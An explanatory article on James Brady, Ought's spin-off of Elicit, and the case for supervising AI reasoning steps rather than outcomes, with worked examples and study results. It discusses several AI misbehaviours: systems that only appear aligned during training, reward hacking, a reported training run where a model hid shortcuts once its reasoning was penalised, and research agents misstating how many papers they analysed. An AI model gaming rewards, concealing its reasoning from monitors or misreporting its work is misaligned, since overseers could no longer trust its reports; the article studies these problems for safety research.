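# James Brady and the engineering of Elicit under Ought's process-supervision approach

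## James Brady's career and Elicit's separation from Ought

James Brady is a software engineer who led engineering at Ought, a nonprofit AI lab, and then at Elicit, the company that Ought spun off in 2023 to run its AI research assistant. Ought's founders proposed making AI systems safer by supervising the steps of their reasoning as well as their answers. Most proposals of this kind stay in papers and blog posts, but Brady ran the team that had to turn this one into a working product. His work therefore bears on whether the idea works when ordinary users depend on it.

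A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions or summarise documents. Outcome supervision means judging or training an AI system only on its final result, while process supervision means judging or training it on the steps it takes to reach that result. Factored cognition means splitting a hard reasoning task into small tasks that people or models can do and check separately. End-to-end training instead optimises all parts of a system together against one signal on its final output.

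Suppose a family hands its tax return to a firm of accountants. Checking only the size of the refund is outcome supervision, while reading the worksheets is process supervision. The firm practises factored cognition when one clerk adds up the wages and another sorts the receipts, each on a sheet that a colleague can check. End-to-end training would mean paying the whole office by the size of the refund and letting everyone change how they work to increase it. That might produce very good accountants, but it might also lead them to invent receipts, and the family could not tell from the refund which had happened.

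### From IBM to Ought

Most public information about Brady's career comes from Brady himself. He described it in June 2024 in *How To Hire AI Engineers*, an article with a companion podcast. He wrote the article with Adam Wiggins, a cofounder of the cloud platform Heroku who was then helping Elicit's staff with their writing. According to the article, Brady left a "comfy engineering job" at IBM in 2008 to go through Y Combinator, the startup accelerator. The Org's *James Brady*, an entry in a third-party directory of company staff, lists a computer science degree at Cambridge from 2002 to 2005, then work at IBM as a performance analyst and team leader on its WebSphere software.

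He went on to found startups in personal knowledge management and developer tools, according to his biography on Elicit's *Our team* page. The Org lists him as cofounder and chief technology officer of Trigger Corp, the firm behind Trigger.io. He then took a team to Square, the payments company, to build its payroll product. His last employer before Ought was Teespring (later renamed Spring), a platform where online creators sell merchandise. He rose there from director of engineering to vice president of technology.

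Brady was managing a large engineering team at Spring when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, which he calls "the watershed moment". His interest in AI seems to be older. On the podcast he dated it to "2019 or so", and The Org lists three online certificates in neural networks from the autumn of 2017. GPT-3 probably turned that interest into a plan to change careers. At first he thought he would need a master's degree in machine learning, and he talked to his boss about a sabbatical or a part-time course.

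In 2021 Brady decided to found a startup that would make products out of new research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He asked Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, to be an adviser. Stuhlmüller instead offered him the job of running the engineering team, "which it turns out was a much better idea", Brady said on the podcast. Brady said he was drawn to the job because Stuhlmüller's group was applying language models to real problems in science and its business model fitted its safety goals.

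Brady does not say when he started. He first wrote to Stuhlmüller in 2021, spent a few months learning about the work, and in June 2024 described the change as three years earlier. He most likely started in the second half of 2021, though early 2022 is also plausible. He calls his employer "Elicit" throughout, but he joined Ought, before Elicit existed as a company. The Org lists the two as separate jobs.

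The 2024 article mentions that Brady wrote about his motives at the time. That piece is hard to trace today, but the closest match may be Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*, a first-person recruiting post from November 2022. Brady probably wrote it, since the writer addresses people with a background like his and thanks Stuhlmüller and several other colleagues but not Brady. The writer's reasons for working on AI safety include the size of the risk, the shortage of talent, and the company of people who are not there just for the pay. A more personal reason is that ordinary software work had come to feel like assembling a Lego set, while work with language models had not.

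### What Ought was

Stuhlmüller founded Ought after a doctorate at MIT and a research post at Stanford. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 interview with him and his colleague Jungwon Byun, he said he chose a nonprofit lab because he wanted to build tools that help people reason and could not hire great engineers to do it in academia. He had considered a startup, but he thought the technology for putting reasoning into machines was not ready.

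Ought's early funding came from people worried about AI risk. In May 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought. The grant page, *Ought — General Support* (2018), describes a new organisation with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was then advising the foundation, also made his own grant. Ought later raised another $3.8 million in donations, according to its *Updates*.

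Byun had worked in financial technology and was looking for something to build in 2019 when a friend introduced her to Stuhlmüller. Models could do little at the time, so Ought ran its first experiments with people acting as the AI. One participant read a whole text, and another had to judge the first one's work after reading only part of it, much as a person might one day have to oversee a system that can read far more than any human.

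For these experiments, the team had to choose what participants would reason about, and the candidates included essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts. Stuhlmüller wrote in 2022 that when an experiment failed, the team often could not tell whether it had picked a bad task or the method did not work. Building a product would help, because a plan for real use narrows down which tasks matter. Byun gave Latent Space a simpler reason, which was that if you publish research, somebody else still has to build it into a product. At the start of 2021, they decided to build one themselves.

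Ought began that product, Elicit, with literature reviews, which find and summarise earlier studies, because careful methods for them already existed and researchers most wanted help there. A user asks a question, and Elicit finds academic papers, pulls the relevant facts from each and summarises them. In August 2022 Ought's staff answered public questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. According to the *AMA*, Ought had ten staff, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month.

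One questioner asked how Ought planned to fund this work. The staff were experimenting with donations from researchers who used Elicit. They thought they might later launch more commercial spin-off products, such as a service for running Elicit on an organisation's own documents, but nobody mentioned turning the project into a company.

### The 2023 separation

On 25 September 2023, the board of Ought (2023) announced that the nonprofit had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now an independent public benefit corporation, and that most of the staff had moved there. Board members Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt decided to make the sale. The board said that none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company, that nonprofit lawyers advised them, and that they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

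The board gave two reasons for the sale. Elicit could raise money and grow as a company, which the board thought was the best way to pursue Ought's mission. Ought also received an equity stake, which the board thought made the sale prudent even on narrow financial grounds. The statement does not include the price or the size of the stake, so outsiders cannot check whether the sale was financially prudent. Ought planned to do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

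Elicit confirmed in its own announcement that it had raised a $9 million seed round led by the venture fund Fifty Years. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of GitHub. By then more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month, about twenty times as many as the previous summer.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The details vary by state. In Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. At least every two years, they must report to shareholders on how the company has pursued that benefit.

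These duties are fairly loose. The law sets no limit on profit, and only shareholders with a large enough holding (2% of the shares in an unlisted company) can sue to enforce the balance, so users cannot sue if they think the company has dropped its mission. The legal form allows directors to put a mission ahead of revenue but does not require it, and it does not commit a company to any particular technical method. Elicit's announcement described the mission as scaling up good reasoning, starting with researchers, and did not mention process supervision. Two weeks later, Elicit published a post that named process supervision as one of the company's two main contributions to AI safety.

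These events are in some tension with what Stuhlmüller had written in the 2022 question session, when somebody asked why Ought's approach was better than working directly on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). As part of his answer, he listed risks of doing research and product development at once. An impressive research demonstration might be no use to customers, and the features customers wanted might teach the team nothing about alignment. Sometimes the best fix for a product problem would be a bigger model. He thought the combination had worked well so far but needed constant attention, and he imagined that the team would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

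Stuhlmüller wrote that line. The answer appears among the comments on his forum profile, under the name stuhlmueller. Readers could easily mistake the line for Brady's, because a comment by Brady comes directly after it in the thread.

In his comment, Brady instead wrote that the field lacked "safety attractors", his term for safer methods that others adopt because they also work competitively. He hoped that Elicit would prove such methods possible and that others would then copy the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

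The two comments support different answers on whether Elicit should have become a company, although neither man was discussing that. By Brady's reasoning, a company is the better demonstration. If a donor-funded lab succeeds with a safer method, a sceptic can credit the donors, and that explanation is weaker once customers are paying. By Stuhlmüller's reasoning, investors add to a pressure that was already hard to resist. Ought's 2022 recruiting post, probably written by Brady, partly expresses the same worry: with too many "crowd-pleasing widgets" the team would neglect its mission, and with too much research it would prove process-based systems interesting but not useful.

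The board's statement does not address Stuhlmüller's worry. He raised it in only one sentence of a long answer, and he was guessing about a situation he was not in. He later ran the for-profit as its chief executive.

Brady does not appear to have commented publicly on the separation. The four comments on his forum profile all come from the 2022 session. The closest he gets is a remark in the 2024 article about a business model that fitted the safety goals. Even that remark is a little odd, because he was describing what attracted him in 2021, when his future employer was a nonprofit.

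Elicit passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue within four months of launching as a business, Latent Space reported in 2024. In February 2025 it announced a further $22 million in funding to expand beyond academia. By 2026 it was writing largely for drug companies, and in April it said it had held more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers. It was still advertising a review tool that lets users trace and audit every step. This is marketing copy and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that checkable steps were not hard to sell to the new customers.

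### Brady's titles

Brady was head of engineering at Ought and then at Elicit. Longterm Wiki's *Elicit Team Page* preserves a copy of the company's staff list from 20 March 2026, which still lists him in that post. Elicit's current team page, which is undated, lists him as head of government partnerships. Justin Reppert, a machine learning engineer with a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics, now leads engineering.

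Brady had founded companies before Elicit, but Elicit's team page lists only Stuhlmüller and Byun as its cofounders. Although Stuhlmüller started Ought before Byun arrived, he told Latent Space that the organisation had changed so much since then that it was fair to say she cofounded it. In a 2024 article, Brady calls Stuhlmüller the founder of Elicit and describes himself as head of engineering.

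## Why Ought wanted to supervise reasoning steps

Brady's hope for "safety attractors" built on an argument that his colleagues Stuhlmüller and Byun had made in April 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Brady gave feedback on a draft, according to the acknowledgements in Ought's own copy (2022). The two founders thought almost nothing in the post was new, and they gave most of the credit for whatever was new to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at the AI lab DeepMind.

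Part of Ought's case concerned what AI systems would become good at, rather than danger. A company can find out within minutes whether a video kept people watching, but waiting thirty years to score a forecast about a vaccine is impractical. If AI systems learn only from results, they will probably get good at holding attention and persuading people sooner than they get good at policy or long-range planning. When results take decades, the quality of the reasoning may be all that people can judge. People already trust some work on this basis. With no record of earlier launches to go by, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts.

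### The safety argument

Stuhlmüller restated the safety case in Ought's August 2022 question session, after a developer named Yonatan Cale asked why Elicit would not "kill us all". His answer and the April post together come to four steps:

1. Feedback on results cannot separate a system that means well from one that behaves well only during training.
2. When nobody optimises the parts of a system together, the system does less of its computation out of sight.
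3. Small tasks are easier to specify, test and interpret than large ones.
4. So a system composed of small, separately understood parts is easier to trust.

The claim about feedback comes from an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, on how AI systems might take over. If people rate a system's answers and train the whole system to get high ratings, a system that shares their aims earns the same ratings as one that only pleases them until it no longer has to. Stuhlmüller and Byun added that a capable enough system would raise its ratings in whatever way was easiest, which might include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

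Ought's example of hidden computation was MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind trained its three neural networks together to win, so the one that appears to model how the game unfolds does not have to represent the game in a way a person could understand. If engineers train each part on its own job, the part is more likely to do what its name suggests. Stuhlmüller called this "interpretability-by-construction". He did not expect to eliminate end-to-end training, which he called "ML's magic juice", but thought even a modest reduction would help.

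None of this gives anyone a commercial reason to build such a system. Brady, who thought alignment researchers already had some idea of what to avoid, supplied one in his comment on safety attractors. His comment adds a fifth premise:

5. A system built from separately supervised parts can perform well enough that others copy it out of self-interest.

In the April post, Stuhlmüller and Byun had used "attractor" in a slightly different sense, to mean an architecture that people find hard to leave once they have adopted it. They thought outcome-based systems were the stronger attractor, because engineers can almost always improve any single measure by training everything together, even though this obscures what the parts mean. They hoped an advanced process-based system would reject changes to itself that blurred the roles of its parts, but admitted that this was the weaker of the two effects.

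A LessWrong commenter asked why anyone maintaining such a system would give it that rule when every commercial pressure favored the opposite. The commenter thought reuse was more promising, because one general vision network can serve many kinds of robot and spread its training cost across them. Brady's version is closer to the commenter's than to the founders', since it relies on competitors' interests. That makes it more believable but also easier to refute, because rivals will not copy a product that performs worse.

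Ought knew that competing with end-to-end training would be hard. In its April 2022 companion post, *Elicit*, the team wrote that setting up a new workflow from small tasks would need "near-zero friction" to keep up. At the time, each new task took a lot of labour, including training data from contractors and gold standards (human-verified answers for checking the model's answers). Small errors could also build up along a chain of tasks.

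### Objections from the question session

Cale's first worry was that the submodels, which handle the small tasks, might be misaligned. If short tasks or human feedback were enough to make a submodel safe, he asked, why not use the same methods on one big model? Stuhlmüller replied that a smaller model is less likely to be scheming without anyone noticing. A narrow task also makes it easier to collect feedback on cases like those the model will handle in use, and easier to attack the model to find its faults.

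This is a good reply for the kind of submodel Brady described in the same thread, which only had to determine whether a paragraph mentioned a placebo. A model has little room to hide a plan in that answer. The reply gets weaker as the parts get larger.

Cale also worried that a collection of well-behaved submodels might, as a whole, be extremely effective at a task that nobody had really meant to set. He guessed that Ought's defence was that Elicit only gives advice and does not act. Stuhlmüller rejected that defence because he saw little difference between advising and acting for an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. He referred Cale back to his main argument, which is mostly about the individual submodels.

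I​n my view of the record this is the least answered objection.

People can know what each part of a system does without knowing whether the parts together do what they wanted. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that process-based systems stay easy to check as they grow, because a program with thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a model trained to produce one known result.

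Stuhlmüller still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him and Byun for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Radically Better Reasoning*. Labenz asked how guarantees about low-level steps could add up to a sound judgement. Stuhlmüller thought it was fairly tractable to check whether a model's claims were consistent, or whether different ways of splitting a task led to the same conclusion. He thought it would be much harder to reduce something like company strategy to fully verifiable pieces.

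The third objection was about misuse. Cale pointed out that good reasoning is useful for almost anything, including planning military robots. Stuhlmüller shared the concern but thought misuse would be easier to handle than alignment, because people already deal with similar problems and Ought could monitor and restrict use. In April, Ought had responded to a related worry that Elicit might speed up dangerous AI research. The team argued that if Elicit were useful enough to do that, it would also be very useful for safety research. That is true, but a tool that helps both fields equally may still do more for the larger field.

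Brady addressed a milder version of the problem when another participant asked whether Elicit would encourage confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. He divided the people at risk into those who end up with one-sided evidence by accident and those who look for it. For the first group, Elicit showed papers that reached different conclusions and did not rank papers much higher for being heavily cited. He conceded that Elicit might be slightly more useful to the second group than other tools for now, but he doubted this would last.

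### Rewarding steps during training

"Process supervision" has two meanings. Ought's version is mainly an architecture in which separate models or calls handle separate tasks and people can inspect what passes between them. The term can also mean training a single model by rewarding each good step in the solutions it writes out. A company can use either approach without the other. It can build a checkable workflow from models that someone else trained only on results, or it can reward the steps of one large model whose internal workings nobody can inspect.

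*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a 2023 LessWrong post, distinguishes Ought's proposal from one by Open Philanthropy cofounder Holden Karnofsky, which is about the reward an AI system receives. According to a later update to the post, Karnofsky's idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

The safety case for rewarding steps is that it gives an assistant less reason to influence its users' tastes. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can earn more by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later change in their tastes earns the assistant nothing for the earlier action. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made this argument in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), where they also reported what they described as the first comprehensive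 comparison of process- and outcome-based training on a language task. They cited Ought's post, and Uesato had commented on its draft.

The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model. For the most outcome-based method, they had the model write many solutions, kept those with the right final answer and trained it on them. For the simplest process-based method, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people. They also trained reward models, which score solutions so that a system can pick the best of many attempts. They trained one kind on final answers and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

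| Training method | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, plus outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two approaches got about the same number of answers right, but the model trained only on final answers made reasoning errors more often. In one problem, it correctly answered that a character used 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

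One result complicates the case for paying people to label reasoning steps. The reward model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time, so it had apparently learned to check the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour such as manipulation can earn high ratings.

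OpenAI ran a larger test the following year. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. People marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model then estimated the chance that every step in a solution was correct, and the researchers chose the solution with the highest score.

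That method solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than an outcome reward model did. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams that could not have been in the model's training data, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, using the large process model instead of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data they tried.

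Lightman and colleagues described this as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer, and here the safer method performed better. This was the best early evidence for Brady's premise, and it came nine months after his comment. But the team never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that process supervision makes a better checker and left open whether it makes a better or safer problem-solver. OpenAI also cautioned in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond maths.

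### Competition from outcome-trained models

The labs then largely trained models on outcomes instead. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned reward. For maths and code, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests.

Elicit responded in January 2025 with an essay, *Against RL*. Stuhlmüller probably wrote it, since the writer talks about launching a feature for Elicit and thanks Byun and Brady for comments. Brady seems to have contributed only comments, so the essay's views are not necessarily his.

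The essay uses psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The writer argued that models had learned to think slowly when answering but still learned in the fast way, with each example adjusting the network by a fixed rule. A person whose new feature fails can ask whether the design was bad or nobody wanted it, and can work out which beliefs not to change. Models learn far less from each failure through reinforcement learning. It also tends to make their reasoning harder to read (an early version of R1 mixed languages as it worked). The writer considered the most serious problem to be that it rewards models for gaming their tests.

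The essay concedes in one heading that "RL will succeed before it fails", and the writer expected people to be amazed when it succeeded. Any replacement would have to turn more computing power into better answers. The writer had no such method and guessed that it would take a significant rethinking. This is a problem for Brady's premise, because companies copy what works now. A warning that RL will fail later gives them a safety reason to switch, and Brady hoped not to rely on safety reasons.

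Step-by-step rewards also have problems when they come from process reward models, which are themselves trained. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a system trained directly against such a model can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes checking each step with fixed programs instead, which keeps the supervision of steps but removes the trained model that a system could learn to exploit.

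Google reported a more worrying result in October 2026. During a small, non-production training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while talk of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

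This was one small run, and it penalised talk of shortcuts rather than marking each step of a proof right or wrong. But both methods reward or penalise what a model writes, which may not be how it reached its answer, as Uesato and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. Ought's architecture is less exposed to this problem because people can check what each submodel received and returned without relying on the submodel's own explanation. Still, a single call to a modern reasoning model can contain a lot of reasoning that nobody outside sees.

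In the 2026 interview, Stuhlmüller similarly distinguished between a model's written thoughts, which he was unsure how far to trust, and its tool calls, the recorded actions it takes to open a file or run a search. If a model draws conclusions about a paper and the record shows that it never opened the methods section, a reader knows something is wrong. He also described an informal test in which his team asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers they had actually analysed, general-purpose models replied that they had not done all 100. He blamed training on outputs. Ought's argument predicts this kind of failure, though the evidence here is an anecdote from someone selling an alternative.

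Stuhlmüller also gave a reason why readable reasoning might last because it works well. Some researchers have tried to let models think in streams of numbers instead of words, an approach called neuralese. He argued that words allow error correction because a listener can round a slightly wrong word to the right one, whereas small errors in continuous numbers can build up. He thought computers are digital for roughly the same reason. He had expected neuralese to do better than it had by then, and he hoped nobody would make it work.

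Elicit now runs on models that other companies trained on outcomes. Its research agent writes a short program that sends defined tasks to other agents, so the steps run as written. This keeps the workflow checkable but gives up much of the original claim that its parts are small and do little hidden computation. Stuhlmüller called the choice between checking results and checking process "still open". He thought Anthropic had recently launched a workflows feature with similar properties, which is about the closest the interview comes to an example of a safety attractor. But he said he had not followed it closely, and Anthropic could easily have arrived at the same design independently.

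## Splitting a research question into steps that can be checked

Supervising steps helps only if the work is divided into steps that a person can check. In Ought's 2022 question session, Cale asked for typical tasks that a submodel might do and good answers it might give, adding that the example did not have to work yet. Brady showed what dividing the work might look like, using the question "Was this a double-blind study?"

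In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment, so their expectations are less likely to distort the results. Brady said that researchers spent a lot of time on questions about the strength of a study's evidence.

Brady split the question into whether the trial kept participants from knowing who got which treatment and whether it kept researchers from knowing. For the participants, a system would have to determine whether there was a placebo (a dummy treatment) and whether people knew they were getting it. It would pick out the paragraphs that might mention a placebo and ask a submodel about each one, "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" Brady wrote that a typical response might be a confidence level and the most relevant phrases from the paragraph.

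### A worked example

Here is a short trial report, invented for illustration:

1. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of magnesium for leg cramps had mixed results.
2. Each evening, participants took a magnesium tablet or a tablet that looked and tasted the same but contained no magnesium.
3. No participant learned which tablet they had taken until the trial ended.
4. Halfway through, the nurses who counted the cramps used the allocation list to order more tablets.

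A system might return these answers, which are also invented:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does paragraph 1 state there was a placebo? | Yes | 62% | "Earlier placebo-controlled trials" |
| Does paragraph 2 state there was a placebo? | Yes | 93% | "looked and tasted the same" |
| Did participants know their group? | No | 96% | "No participant learned" |
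| Did the researchers know the groups? | Yes | 88% | "the nurses [...] used the allocation list" |

Brady did not spell out how to combine the answers, but simple rules are enough here. The trial had a placebo if any paragraph describes one. It blinded participants if it had a placebo and they did not know which group they were in. It was double-blind only if the researchers did not know the participants' groups either. The nurses knew, so the trial was not double-blind.

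The first answer in the table is wrong because paragraph 1 is about other trials. A reader can see this from the supporting phrase without opening the report. The mistake does no harm here, since paragraph 2 describes a real placebo, but it could produce a wrong answer for a trial that had none. To guard against this confusion, Elicit at the time prompted the model to ignore other papers cited in the text, according to *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), which describes work by Brady's colleagues at Ought.

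Omissions are harder to notice. If the system never found paragraph 4, it might answer that the researchers didn't know either, and no highlighted phrase would point to the nurses. To catch the error, the reader would have to question why the answer had so little support.

### How errors build up

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, all ten must be right, and errors in different steps are independent. If each step is right with probability *p*, the whole chain is right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 60% when each step is 95% accurate and about 90% when each is 99% accurate.

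The rule that any one paragraph can establish a placebo has a different weakness, which is that splitting the work more finely makes each question easier but gives the system more chances to be wrong. If a 60-paragraph report describes a study with no placebo, and the submodel wrongly answers yes for 1% of paragraphs, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

If each call is 95% accurate, taking the majority answer from three independent calls raises accuracy to about 99.3% per step. Ten steps then all succeed about 93% of the time, but this takes three times as many calls. Calls to the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If all three misread the sentence about earlier trials, the vote only makes the mistake look better supported. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If three independent calls are each right 40% of the time, the majority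 is right only about 35% of the time.

Answering a question by a second method is often better than repeating the first. In a sample run that Reppert and colleagues published, one branch of their program output reasoning that participants in an antibiotic trial could tell which group they were in, although the placebo came in an identical bottle, and returned "unclear". Another branch checked each paragraph separately and found the placebo, so the final answer was still right.

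Checking each step can also help a lot. If a checker catches four out of five mistakes and those mistakes are fixed, accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the accuracy of the ten-step chain rises from 60% to 90%. This assumes that the checker seldom rejects good work, but early language models often rejected it.

*Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial from Ought (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), shows a model checking a correct four-step solution to a school maths problem. The model gave the individual steps between a 51% and an 83% chance of being right. These multiply to 18%, lower than the 32% it gave when judging the whole solution at once. Multiplying is reasonable because the model rated each step assuming the earlier ones were right, but the model was a poor judge of arithmetic. The tutorial leaves readers the exercise of working out how anyone could confidently conclude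 that an answer is correct if neither kind of check gives a high probability.

### ICE and its traces

Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) for writing and debugging programs made of many model calls. It released ICE as open-source software in autumn 2022 and said the tool had been useful in work on Elicit (Ought, 2022).

A developer writes an ICE program, called a recipe, as ordinary Python functions. In one of the tutorial's recipes, the first function puts a paragraph and a question into a prompt and asks the model how likely it is that the paragraph answers the question. A second function does this for every paragraph at once and keeps the three with the highest scores. A third gives those three to the model and asks for an answer. When Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked who took part in a real trial, the model gave the opening paragraph about a 2.5% chance of answering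 the question.

The same recipe can send its small tasks to a model, to a person, or to a person who starts from the model's draft. The tool's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* reproduces, tests a recipe by whether the overall answer would be good if a person did each step well in isolation. This test distinguishes a bad plan from a good plan that a weak model carries out badly.

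ICE records the inputs and outputs of each call as the recipe runs. The developer can open this record, called a trace, in a browser. It shows the calls as a tree, in the order they ran, and as a table that the developer can sort and filter. Clicking a call shows its exact prompt, response and the code behind it.

Suppose a recipe wrongly labels the magnesium trial as double-blind. The final answer doesn't show which step failed, so the developer opens the question about the researchers and checks which paragraphs the submodel received. If paragraph 4 is missing, the search for relevant text failed and needs to be improved. If it is there, the submodel processed it incorrectly, and the developer needs a better prompt or a stronger model.

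Brady's part in ICE seems to have been mostly managerial. Reppert and colleagues credit Jason Zukewich with getting the tool started and Luke Stebbing with building features, and they thank Brady for helping Stebbing and Reppert manage their work. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, lists the release note, *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022), under Brady's account, so he shares credit for the announcement.

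### Iterated decomposition

Reppert and colleagues turned this kind of debugging into a routine. The developer starts with a simple recipe, runs it on questions that have gold standards, and scores the results. For each wrong answer, the developer uses the trace to find the step that failed. The developer might then split that step further, give it more context or rewrite its prompt. Then the developer runs everything again.

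The team tried the routine on three tasks: identifying placebos, following participants through trials, and answering questions about research papers on language technology. They compared their results with the method Elicit was using at the time, which picked the most relevant paragraph and had a version of GPT-3 answer from it. These are the scores on papers held back for testing:

| Task | Before | After | Test cases |
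|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: was there one? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| Placebo: what was it? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Participants: which experiments did the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Participants: which groups were in each trial? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Participants: did they stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-technology papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The traces made the first repair fairly obvious. Elicit's method had missed the placebo in 14 trials, and in every case the search had failed to find the clearest statement of it. The team added two branches, one that examined the trial's groups and one that asked about every paragraph, much as Brady had suggested. Accuracy rose to 98%. The traces then showed, as the overall score could not, that nearly all the improvement came from the paragraph branch. The other branch repeatedly returned the answer that participants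 might know their group, so it contributed almost nothing.

These gains are real but easy to overrate. Correct descriptions of placebos rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 trials. For the yes-or-no question, the team also wrote a crude rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" (meaning that everyone knows who gets which treatment). The rule used no language model and scored 94%, two trials short of the elaborate recipe, but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

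The routine also depends on knowing the correct answers. Two contractors wrote an answer to each placebo and participant question, and a trusted Ought worker then decided the final version, usually after substantial changes. This is fine for improving a product, but Ought's safety argument is mostly about questions whose answers nobody can check. For those questions, a developer would have to judge each step on its own logic, which this work did not test.

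### How finely to split

Adding steps did not always improve accuracy. On the participant task, after improving the search for relevant paragraphs, the team tried adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs and dropped the unnecessary ones. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% on trial groups and from 61% to 54% on whether people stuck to the treatment. Giving the answering step a few examples of good answers instead raised accuracy to 86% and 70%.

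In the 2022 question session, Stuhlmüller worried that Ought might "over-apply the decomposition hammer". He thought this was probably fine as long as the team changed course quickly, because finding out where splitting helps was part of the research.

Brady came to a similar view from the opposite starting point. On the 2024 podcast accompanying his article with Wiggins, he described an early project at his new job. The team wanted a model to write text with numbered citations, and he wanted structured output, a fixed format that would guarantee that every citation appeared and matched its footnote. Brady recalled that Stuhlmüller's attitude was to "give it a couple of examples and it'll probably be fine", then tidy up the result with a regular expression, a pattern that finds text of a certain form.

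This "really did not sit well" with Brady, who objected that the model "could literally say anything". He had spent about 15 years writing conventional software, where a programmer can usually control what happens after validating the user's input. He later called the episode his starkest introduction to an "ML first" mindset, in which engineers use machine learning as much as they can and accept less control.

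He concluded that if engineers ask too much of a model at once, its output becomes confused, repetitive or off topic. If they constrain it too tightly or "slice and dice" the problem too much, they waste some of its ability. He thought the extra work of handling surprises at the end was worth it. He gave no figures for how often the citations were correct, so his account is better evidence of how he changed his mind than of which method worked better.

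A fixed format can guarantee that every "[2]" has a matching footnote, and a regular expression can catch one that does not, but somebody still has to check whether the cited paper supports the sentence. Researchers care about that check most, and it can be a separate step even if the model writes the text freely.

Brady's colleague Byun had described the work differently a couple of months earlier. She told Latent Space that Elicit took the steps an expert would follow, broke them down "as granularly as possible" and trained models to do each one. She said this made it easier to see where something had gone wrong. Brady and Wiggins did want applicants to have some experience of factored cognition, including deciding which parts of a problem need a language model and which ordinary code can handle. Brady also guessed, and so far seems to have been right, that careful prompt wording would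 soon matter less, while choosing the right questions to ask a model would stay difficult for longer.

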